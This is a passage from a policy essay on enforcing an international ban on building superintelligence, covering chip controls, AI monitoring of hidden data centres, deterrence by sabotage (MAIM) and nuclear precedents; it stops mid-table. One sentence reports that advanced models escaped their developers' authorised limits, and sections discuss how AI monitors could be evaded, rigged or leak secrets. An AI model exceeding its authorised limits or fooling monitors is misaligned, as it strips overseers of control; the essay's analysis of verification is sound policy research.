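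Permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, have lasted much longer. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s and still uses them. The armed forces that hold the weapons want the locks to work, guards stop strangers from experimenting on them, and the government pays specialists to replace old designs. Today's locks are several generations removed from the originals, so only the programme, and no single lock design, has been shown to last sixty years.

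Three cases prove little, but they suggest that a control lasts longer when the owner wants it, when outsiders cannot study it freely, and when someone keeps improving it. AI chips under a ban would have only some of these advantages. Inspectors could guard the data centres, as soldiers guard warheads. But a government that had turned against the ban would, like the owner of a DVD player, have no wish to keep the control and be free to study the hardware, and it would also have a national laboratory to help.

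### An institution that keeps redesigning the control

A chip design from the 2030s is unlikely to enforce a ban in 2060, so the ban would depend on a lasting institution with the money, staff and authority to keep replacing the design. The institution would pay experts to attack its own controls, order owners to retire chips with serious flaws, and lower the compute limits as algorithms improved. The technical body in the MIRI draft could do this work if governments kept funding it and allowed it to recall chips. It would also need engineers who understood the newest hardware, although the ban would shrink the industry that trains them.

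Cheaper monitoring would be one of the institution's most valuable products. In Gan's scenario, shorter breakout times make each country spend more on monitoring to deter the other from cheating, until the cost exceeds what either gains from the agreement. With the assumed costs, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. The institution would have to keep finding such savings for decades, and nothing in Gan's example suggests it could if computing power kept doubling every six months.

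Evidence that a fixed control can last would count against this conclusion. Governments could give unmodified chips to several hostile laboratories for ten years and see whether any defeated the control. Researchers could also train models with the same amount of compute each year and measure how much they improve, to test whether algorithmic progress stops at a fixed scale. If no laboratory defeated the control and the models stopped improving, a compute limit and a chip control that were never redesigned might be enough.

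The institution might also be inadequate. If developers learned to train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, chip controls could no longer enforce the ban, even if engineers kept redesigning them.

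## Could AI systems keep watch for violations indefinitely?

Chip controls work only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips away from prohibited work, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less hardware. If it does, inspectors will be monitoring only the computing power that governments disclose.

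The search would involve checking thousands of buildings every month for decades. People do this kind of work badly because their attention fades when nothing happens. Software does not have that problem, but it makes errors of its own, and rival governments would have to believe its results.

### Verification without AI

Under the MIRI draft, states declare their large clusters and inspectors check them on site. Article X covers what states do not declare and relies mainly on rival states' intelligence services. Parties may use satellites and other remote sensing, and they promise not to interfere with one another's surveillance or hide activities from it. The technical body collects the results but has no spies of its own. Scher and colleagues think fear of a rival's superintelligence gives governments enough reason to look.

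Article X also protects whistleblowers, including suppliers and public officials. It voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them, treats retaliation as a violation of the treaty, and has parties offer asylum to them and their families. Nuclear safeguards don't protect whistleblowers in this way. People working on a secret project might well report it, since a superintelligence would endanger them too. But a small project has fewer people who could report it.

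A party that suspects a violation can first ask the other state for an explanation, which that state must give within five days. The suspecting party can also request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. The Council can order at most 20 such inspections a year in any one state, unless it changes the limit by consensus.

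The Council also needs consensus to order an inspection, so the United States and China could each veto one on their own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

Physical evidence gets weaker as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and draws about as much power as many ordinary businesses.

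Sales records can help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unexplained, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI, which was looking only for large sites, had identified facilities holding only 15% of the total. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

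### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Only about 275 inspectors regularly do this work, so the agency relies on equipment to monitor sites between visits. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or tampered with equipment.

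The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports availability above 99.9% for the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended sensors. Many of these devices send their data directly to the agency's offices. The IAEA has also started using AI to review camera images. By mid-2025 it had authorised a deep-learning system at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency says this saves inspectors substantial time, but gives no figure.

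IAEA inspectors can also visit some locations at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice. They made 183 such visits worldwide in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. By that standard, 20 challenge inspections a year in a single state is a generous allowance.

Nuclear inspectors have an important advantage over anyone monitoring an AI ban, because uranium and plutonium leave traces that a laboratory can find in a swab of dust. A prohibited training run leaves no such residue, and it uses the same chips as legal work.

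Even the best equipment depends on the host country's consent and on peace. In Ukraine, unattended monitors helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material at sites that inspectors could not easily reach. In Iran, the IAEA (2026) stopped all field checks in February because of the military conflict, and by June it had resumed only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. The agency had told Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted, and better image analysis would not have changed that.

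Monitoring equipment also has to be replaced over time. By June 2025 the IAEA had about 55,600 registered items of equipment, which had cost more than €259 million, and it expected that from the late 2020s replacement costs would exceed its past funding. Monitoring an AI ban until 2060 would mean paying for several generations of such equipment.

### What AI could add

The most obvious use of AI for monitoring is to read satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report results from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They treat this as evidence that data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, but note that it is a single analysis. A state that disguised its cooling equipment might be able to hide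 a larger site than those four. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A treaty's monitors need to know a classifier's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate, because one that labelled every warehouse a data centre would also find every hidden site. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which used AI to map the world's solar farms and onshore wind turbines from satellite images, needed a second model to filter out false detections. Solar farms and wind turbines are also much easier to recognise than a data centre inside a plain building, and their owners rarely try to hide them.

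AI could also look for patterns across different records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system, modelled on those banks use against money laundering, that would combine building permits, electricity and water use, job advertisements and satellite images. A warehouse that suddenly needed a large grid connection and advertised for data-centre technicians would stand out, even if neither fact was suspicious alone. This would work best in countries that publish such records.

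It would be less useful against a project spread over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes an evader who gathers thousands of GPUs in secret and splits them into clusters below the reporting threshold. If inspectors found one cluster, its owner could deny doing anything prohibited.

At declared sites, AI could help inspectors choose which declared jobs to rerun. If they picked 1% of job segments at random, a false declaration covering 300 segments would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping detection. AI could improve on random choice by flagging jobs whose power use or network traffic did not match their description. Inspectors would also have to account for all of each chip's running time, because rerunning declared jobs cannot reveal undeclared ones.

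The most ambitious use would be at military sites, where foreign inspectors are rarely allowed. An AI system could run on an isolated computer inside the site, read the code and the records of each job, and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". The host could then erase the system, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on something similar for nuclear weapons material between 1996 and 2002. Their device would have measured a sealed container and shown only a pass or a fail. They built prototypes but never put the system into use.

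### Too many alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 sites in a large country every month and wrongly flags 1% of them each time. It would produce 10,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 1,200 false alarms a year. At 20 inspections a year, inspectors would need 60 years to investigate one year's false alarms.

Ten thousand sites is a realistic figure, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. A search for hidden clusters would have to include other buildings as well. If the monitor checked a million buildings, the same error rate would give 120,000 false alarms a year.

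To produce no more than 20 false alarms from 10,000 sites, the monitor could wrongly flag at most one check in 6,000. Its designers could reduce false alarms by making it less sensitive, but it would then miss more real violations.

Adding checks between the alarm and the inspection is more promising. Suppose that one of the 10,000 sites hides a prohibited cluster. The monitor flags it 90% of the time, which gives about 11 real alarms a year. Analysts then compare each alarm with power and purchase records, and the requesting state asks the host to explain those that remain. Suppose each of these two checks dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones.

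| After this step | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite monitor | 1,200 | 10.8 | 0.9% |
| Power and purchase records | 120 | 9.7 | 7.5% |
| Explanation from the host | 12 | 8.7 | 42% |

The 12 false alarms would fit within the inspection limit, and the first inspection of the hidden site would settle the matter.

These numbers optimistically assume that the steps make unrelated mistakes. A hospital with large chillers also draws a lot of steady power, so it might fail the first two checks together. A government hiding a cluster would prepare a convincing explanation, so the last step might be more likely to dismiss the real alarm than the false ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, finds that it is still unclear how to combine verification methods so that they cover one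 another's weaknesses.

False alarms would also tend to recur at the same buildings. If the monitor wrongly flagged the same 100 sites every month, inspectors could visit each site once, identify the cause of the error and ignore repeats of it. These visits would take five years rather than sixty. But a cleared building would then be a good place to hide a cluster, so inspectors would have to return from time to time.

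### Monitors have to change

A monitor that worked in 2030 might not work in 2050, because architects will design new kinds of buildings and engineers will cool chips in new ways. More efficient chips would draw less power for the same work, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research into them. A government with a copy of the monitor could also test disguises against it until one went undetected.

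Retraining an image classifier would easily fit within the ban, because it can take far fewer than the 10²² operations at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. Monitoring is harder when it needs broader abilities, such as reading unfamiliar code to judge whether a medical project hides general-purpose training. A monitor for that work might have to improve as quickly as the people trying to deceive it. A secret project that had already built a model above the legal limit could use it to disguise its code, while the monitor would still have to stay under the limit.

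The technical body could license a larger training run for monitoring, as it may for medicine. However, the inspectors would then own the most capable legal AI in the world, and each improvement in evasion would be a reason to build a stronger one. Some proposals would have such a system enforce the ban as well as watch for violations. A very capable monitor would need supervision, and in 2026 leading developers reported that their oversight had not reliably kept their most advanced models within authorised limits.

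Governments could often improve monitoring more safely by collecting better data than by using more capable AI. A simple program with readings from a power meter inside a building might well outperform a much more capable one that has only images of the roof. With better data, the monitoring system could stay well below the ban's limits, though more meters and records would mean more surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong.

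Older models that people may still use are another problem. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously pose this danger, but warned that the longer capabilities advanced before a ban, the harder it would be to monitor what models were doing.

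However much AI improved, it could not keep dangerous projects visible as they got smaller. If the compute needed for a dangerous system fell threefold a year, a project that first needed 100,000 chips would need about 10,000 after two years and about 1,000 after four. By then, its building would look like a hotel from above. AI monitoring, like a chip limit, could therefore remain effective for decades only if the research ban kept the compute requirement from falling this quickly.

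### Trusting a monitor that a rival trained

Suppose an American company trains the monitor, and the monitor clears every site in the United States. China would have reason to wonder whether the company had trained it to ignore certain buildings, exaggerate Chinese violations, or send Chinese secrets to the United States. Engineers could not settle the matter by examining the model, because they cannot yet work out most of what its weights do.

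One proposal is to stop changing the AI monitor once both governments have tested a version and agreed on it. They would record a digital fingerprint of that version, which inspectors could check before each use. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had altered the model since the agreement, but not that the original was trustworthy. Because the model would stay the same, both governments could also practise evading it. Keeping it secret would prevent this, but the governments most able to build a superintelligence are also the ones that most need to examine the model.

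The two powers could instead build the monitor together. Each would contribute training data, watch the training and test the finished monitor on sites it had secretly disguised on its own territory. Those tests would also measure how well the monitor detects deliberate concealment, which the existing evidence hardly covers. States already supply some of the cameras the IAEA uses to inspect them, and the European Commission helped develop the IAEA's software for reviewing data.

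*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a treaty-verification project at an American national laboratory, perhaps in collaboration with similar work in Britain. Collaboration between allies would help with the engineering, but a monitor built only by allies would do little to reassure China.

Independent national monitors require the least trust, and the MIRI draft already provides for them. The United States and China would each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give both countries all its information unfiltered. Each could then use whatever AI it trusted on the same data, so a hidden flaw in one country's monitor would not affect the other's. Smaller states would have to build their own monitors or rely on one of these two.

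The IAEA already spreads its laboratory work in a similar way. Its network includes 26 laboratories in the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere, and it regularly compares their results to check quality. Governments could likewise test their monitors on cases where everyone knew the answer, which would show whether any monitor was unusually prone to error or bias.

How much governments need to trust an AI monitor depends on what they use it for. If it only flags places to inspect, inspectors can visit and check whether a building is full of chips, so it doesn't matter who trained the software. At a secret military site, the AI's verdict would be the only evidence, so a rigged system could do far more harm. It could also leak information through a long series of verdicts, unless the parties limited the number of questions in advance.

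Independent monitors will sometimes disagree. If the American monitor flagged a Chinese site and the Chinese one did not, China could block the inspection under the Council's consensus rule. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, 20 in each of the first three years, which it could use without the other's approval. Those inspections covered only sites listed in the treaty. An AI ban would need to extend the right of inspection to any building, and both powers would have to accept inspections of their own military bases.

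## Would a standing threat of sabotage or force keep states from breaking out?

Inspectors can find a violation, but they cannot stop a government that carries on after being caught. Sanctions may take years to hurt, and a secret project might finish sooner. Some supporters of a ban therefore want governments to threaten sabotage or attack, hoping they would never have to carry out the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that the members of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". David Abecassis quotes this line in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay that gives his own view, not the institute's.

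### Protective Actions in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that is building ASI, or is about to. These could include cyberattacks, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware. The article applies equally to members, former members, and states that never joined.

The evidence must be credible, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, governments must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians where they can, and they may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a regime. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended,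 or once the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware.

Similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues state theirs explicitly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone understands the consequences. Writing down the conditions might also discourage governments from abusing the power.

Those conditions have gaps. A party can attack without anyone's approval, since the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against themselves. The parties also promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions, but a government seems unlikely to keep that promise while foreign missiles hit its data centres, and a state that never signed would not have made it.

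The legal basis for a strike is also open to challenge. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. But Article 51 refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members could agree among themselves to treat training as an equivalent danger, but a non-member could reasonably call the strike aggression.

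### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, whether or not a treaty authorises them to. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

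*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would have strong reasons to disable another state's superintelligence project before it succeeded. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces, and the rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use them. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to act first, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. The paper compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

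The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, from quiet and limited measures to open and destructive ones. States would begin by spying on one another's AI projects. If a project looked dangerous, a rival might use an insider or a hacker to secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling systems or on the power stations that supplied it. It could then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The state under pressure would have a chance to back down at every step.

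Hendrycks and colleagues offered this as a way to stabilise competition, not to enforce a ban. Both powers would keep developing AI, and the threat of sabotage would deter only the most destabilising projects. The main example is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. They also did not expect the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. A threat used to enforce a ban would have to work for much longer.

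### Enough time to respond

A threat of force can protect a ban only if

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time

because an attack that came after the superintelligence existed would probably be too late.

The MIRI draft gives states only hours or days to explain themselves and admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack. The other steps have no deadline. The table gives an illustrative timetable for a case that goes fairly well.

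| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| A monthly satellite check flags the site | Up to 30 |
| Analysts study the site and the host explains | 10 |
| The Council agrees on an inspection and inspectors enter | 8 |
| Governments decide to attack and carry out the attack | 14 |
| Total | Up to 62 |

Whether 62 days would be fast enough depends on the breakout time for superintelligence, which nobody knows. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion would run too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Enforcers who took 62 days would have about four months left for a second attempt if the violator needed six months, but they would be nearly three weeks late if it needed only six weeks.

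In a world that keeps its AI chips, this margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Suppose that when the ban began, a violator would have needed five years to build a superintelligence with the chips it had. If the compute required fell by a factor of three each year, the time needed would drop below 62 days in a little over three years. If a research ban slowed that decline to a factor of 1.1 each year, the same drop would take about 35 years. A growing stock of legal chips would shorten both periods.

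Governments would have far more time to respond to a breakout if the world had dismantled chipmaking. If rebuilding took the decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect, other governments could take two years to notice and three more to argue, and still have five years to act. They would also have better targets, because a chip factory takes years to build and attackers who missed something could try again.

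Hidden chips left over from before the ban could undo much of this advantage, especially if better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model on a small number of them. Dismantling would also eventually take away the AI services people use today, which is why the MIRI draft keeps the chips.

### Where to draw the line

A state that threatens force has to say, at least roughly, what would lead it to act. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis argues that MAIM's red lines are too unclear and too hard to monitor. A company can automate its research gradually, and each step might seem too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less than they do.

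Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a state may not know when to carry out the threat, which makes the threat less convincing. Abecassis thinks states might have to threaten something else, such as ordinary industry, to get the first inspections.

In the AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor information could lead states to miss a real advance, or to mistake normal activity for a threat and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem, with or without MAIM.

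They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Even so, nobody has taken down the American power grid. If a rival misjudged the line, mild sabotage early on could serve as a warning. This is a fair answer for two governments that talk regularly and understand each other's concerns, but it would be less reassuring if neither had faced a serious case for thirty years.

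Abecassis prefers earlier lines that rivals can see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. An AI ban provides such lines. It is much easier for inspectors to check whether an undeclared building holds more than 16 H100-equivalents than to judge whether an AI system is doing research without human help.

A threat to go to war over an early line is less believable, however. No government would bomb a laboratory for owning 20 chips, and few would bomb one for owning 2,000 if experts thought superintelligence needed a million. Each government would be tempted to wait for clearer evidence, and a patient violator could exploit this by expanding slowly. Fines, loss of hardware and sanctions would be more believable penalties for small violations, with force threatened against a project that continued after them.

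### Would sabotage do more than delay?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, was one of the first detailed responses to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its objection that the consequences for a state of halting its AI programme would be "essentially the same" as those of a MAIM attack, because it would lose the programme either way. If so, a government might as well continue and hope the sabotage failed.

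A standing threat of sabotage or force might well fail to keep states from breaking out. Abecassis points out in MIRI's essay that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved version if someone interferes. A cyberweapon that destroyed hardware would have to reach different kinds of chips in different places before operators noticed and cut the power. In the policy exercises he has seen, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample. The players were also racing each other, which governments that had both accepted a ban might not be.

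Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself. A government that expects attacks must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it continues the research anyway, it shows other states that it is hostile, and they can justify stronger measures. They also think sabotage is currently feasible, because leading developers have poor security, depend on fragile supply chains and use data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily.

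A ban would answer the RAND objection better than MAIM does, at least if people kept their chips. A complying state could keep running existing models, so a violator would risk losing the data centres that served its hospitals, businesses and armed forces as well as the prohibited programme. Delay would also be more useful under a ban meant to gain time for alignment research. If each attack set a violator back two years and enforcers could repeat it indefinitely, the project would never finish, though the countries involved would be more or less permanently at war.

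Enforcers can sabotage or attack a project only if they find it, and inspectors might miss even a large site if its owner hid it. A site that enforcers did find might be underground, or the state might have built several so that it could continue after losing some.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as evidence of bad intentions, but a government could have defensive reasons for it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. If the United States and China both did this, each would be safer from surprise attack, but a later ban would be harder to enforce by sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive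 war.

Other critics doubt that MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence closely enough to work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether states could retaliate reliably or identify who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because its purpose is to disable a project in advance, which an anonymous attack can do. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the argument for MAIM as an example of hype in the AI sector about how military AI will affect deterrence.

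### Giving more states the power to stop a project

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, is meant to make MAIM less dependent on the United States and China. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power used for advanced AI at a few sites far from cities. The organisation would develop AI there under supervision, so the proposal is not a ban, but member states could order a pause.

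The members would also hold remote off-switches for the hardware. Perhaps 30% of the members could together shut down a dangerous project without the consent of the organisation or of a great power. If the switches failed or someone captured the organisation, individual states could still bomb the data centres, which the proposal puts in remote areas partly so that an attack would kill few people.

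This would fix a weakness in the MIRI draft, which lets the United States and China use the consensus rule to protect themselves or each other. But it relies on off-switches that owners cannot defeat, which do not yet exist. The great powers would also have to make their most valuable computers easy for many other countries to destroy.

The strategy assumes that some states would have to be pushed into joining. Under it, France and Britain would warn other countries, including the United States, that developing advanced AI outside a cooperative framework could lead to sabotage and eventually missile strikes. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, which might deter retaliation. Still, it is hard to imagine either government threatening its main ally over a danger the ally did not recognise. The proposal's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

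### What happened in Iraq, Iran and North Korea

States have used force and sabotage against nuclear programmes for more than forty years. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq before it began operating. Iraq then put much more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which foreign governments badly underestimated until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Israel had better results in 2007, when it bombed a reactor under construction in Syria and the Syrian government did not rebuild it.

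After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's remaining weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed them, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, claiming that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. They found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. Inspections backed by force had disarmed Iraq, but the governments relying on those inspections could not tell that Iraq had been disarmed.

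Article XII forbids regime change, so it would not have permitted the 2003 invasion. But it would still let a government act on equally mistaken evidence, because the attacking state judges for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the Council reviews the decision only later.

The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, is the closest precedent for the covert sabotage in MAIM. It made centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant destroy themselves, and the world learned of it in 2010. But Abecassis notes in MIRI's essay that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich far more uranium. Stuxnet would also have been harder to use again, since Iran then knew what to look for.

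In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities. American bombers joined nine days later, partly to disable the Fordow enrichment plant, which lies under a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. The attacks heavily damaged the buildings but could not remove the knowledge of Iranian engineers. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and inspectors could not confirm afterwards where it was.

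Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon after the strikes, and a year later, after another military conflict, the agency had still not regained normal access. The attacks may have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also made a new attempt harder to detect. An attack on a secret AI project could have the same effect if the violator responded by expelling inspectors and moving its remaining chips to smaller sites.

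North Korea's case is the most discouraging. The Clinton administration considered bombing its Yongbyon reactor in 1994, but Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and a war could have killed very large numbers of people there. The United States negotiated a freeze instead, but it later collapsed. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody attacked. Its conventional weapons had protected the programme until the country had a nuclear deterrent.

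These cases suggest that force can cause delays, sometimes long ones, and that it works best when the attackers know where all the targets are. None of the cases involved an attack on a great power.

### Keeping the threat believable for decades

If a ban worked, its enforcers might have no reason to use force for thirty years. By then, the officials who had planned the original strikes would have retired, and their successors would have to persuade presidents who had never seriously considered attacking a data centre.

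A threat can stay believable through a long peace. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet governments still take nuclear deterrence seriously. Nuclear-armed states spend billions of dollars on the weapons, train crews to use them and test missiles where rivals can watch. The threat also concerns an event every leader would recognise as a disaster. By contrast, the enforcers of an AI ban would be threatening to start a war over a computing project, possibly before it had hurt anyone.

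The enforcers would need to keep preparing for that war. American specialists studied Fordow for about fifteen years before the 2025 attack, and the United States had built a bomb heavy enough to reach deep underground. Cyberattacks would need more frequent work, because a software update can remove the flaw that an attack depends on. The enforcers would also need new target lists as data centres moved and shrank. A government might cut the budget for this work long before it renounced the threat, and a rival with good spies would notice the cut.

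Regular use of milder penalties could make a threat of force more credible. If governments had confiscated undeclared chips several times in the previous decade, a violator would have more reason to expect them to act against a larger violation. A sudden threat of missile strikes would sound like a bluff if those governments had ignored small violations to avoid trouble. Regular enforcement would also give officials practice in gathering evidence and agreeing on a response.

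### If the violator has nuclear weapons

The threat would be most believable against a country without nuclear weapons if the United States and China both supported the ban, because the violator would have little hope of defending itself or finding a powerful protector. The threat would be least believable against the United States and China, which are also the countries most likely to be able to build a superintelligence.

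Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Suppose a leader puts the risk at 10% and is considering a strike on a nuclear-armed violator. The strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project, so it would halve the risk of extinction to 5%, but it also has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Some leaders might order the strike if they cared enough about all the future generations that extinction would prevent. But the violator would know that most leaders would probably look for another option.

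Leaders would judge differently if they thought extinction was almost certain. Deterrence therefore depends on how strongly the enforcers believe in the danger, and that belief could weaken over decades in which nobody built a superintelligence. A violator could encourage doubt by publishing evidence that its system was safe, and some of that evidence might be sound.

Covert sabotage would carry less risk of nuclear war than an air strike, especially if the victim could not prove who was responsible. But sabotaging the power supply or communications of a military data centre could still look like the start of a larger attack. The enforcers could instead threaten to resume their own work on superintelligence. This threat would be credible, but carrying it out would end the ban.

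Other governments would have better choices if breaking out of the ban took longer. If a nuclear-armed state had to rebuild its chip industry first, they could spend years cutting off equipment, imposing sanctions and bargaining before they considered an attack. If it still had a million working chips and needed only a few months, they might have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it build the banned AI.

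## Could the knowledge of how to build advanced AI be lost?

Breaking out of a ban would also take longer if nobody remembered how to build the prohibited systems. Uninvention means losing so much know-how that anyone who wanted a technology back would have to reinvent it rather than copy it. It would slow even a nuclear-armed state, without any other government having to threaten war. But AI researchers have published most of the basic ideas in their field, so uninvention is possible only if building advanced AI also takes skills that nobody has managed to write down.

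### What Collins found in the laser laboratories

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on through shared practice and cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and parents teach children by holding the saddle rather than giving them instructions.

The sociologist Harry Collins showed that advanced science depends on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. The design was in print, but every laboratory that got a laser working had been in touch with people who already had one. Some laboratories failed even with that help.

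Although the original builders hid nothing, they could not have written complete instructions because they did not know which details mattered. For example, the wires between certain components had to be short, and a team that did not realise this could follow the published design and still build a laser that did not work.

### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if states stopped designing the weapons, and the designers died without training successors, the weapons would have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. The article draws on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. It was reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996).

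The physicists who started the American atomic bomb programme expected the design to be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of them were needed to solve practical problems that the physicists had not foreseen from the physics, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

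Later programmes knew that the bomb worked, and some had detailed information about it. They still took longer than the Americans had.

| Country | Years from start to first test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 (1942–45) | None |
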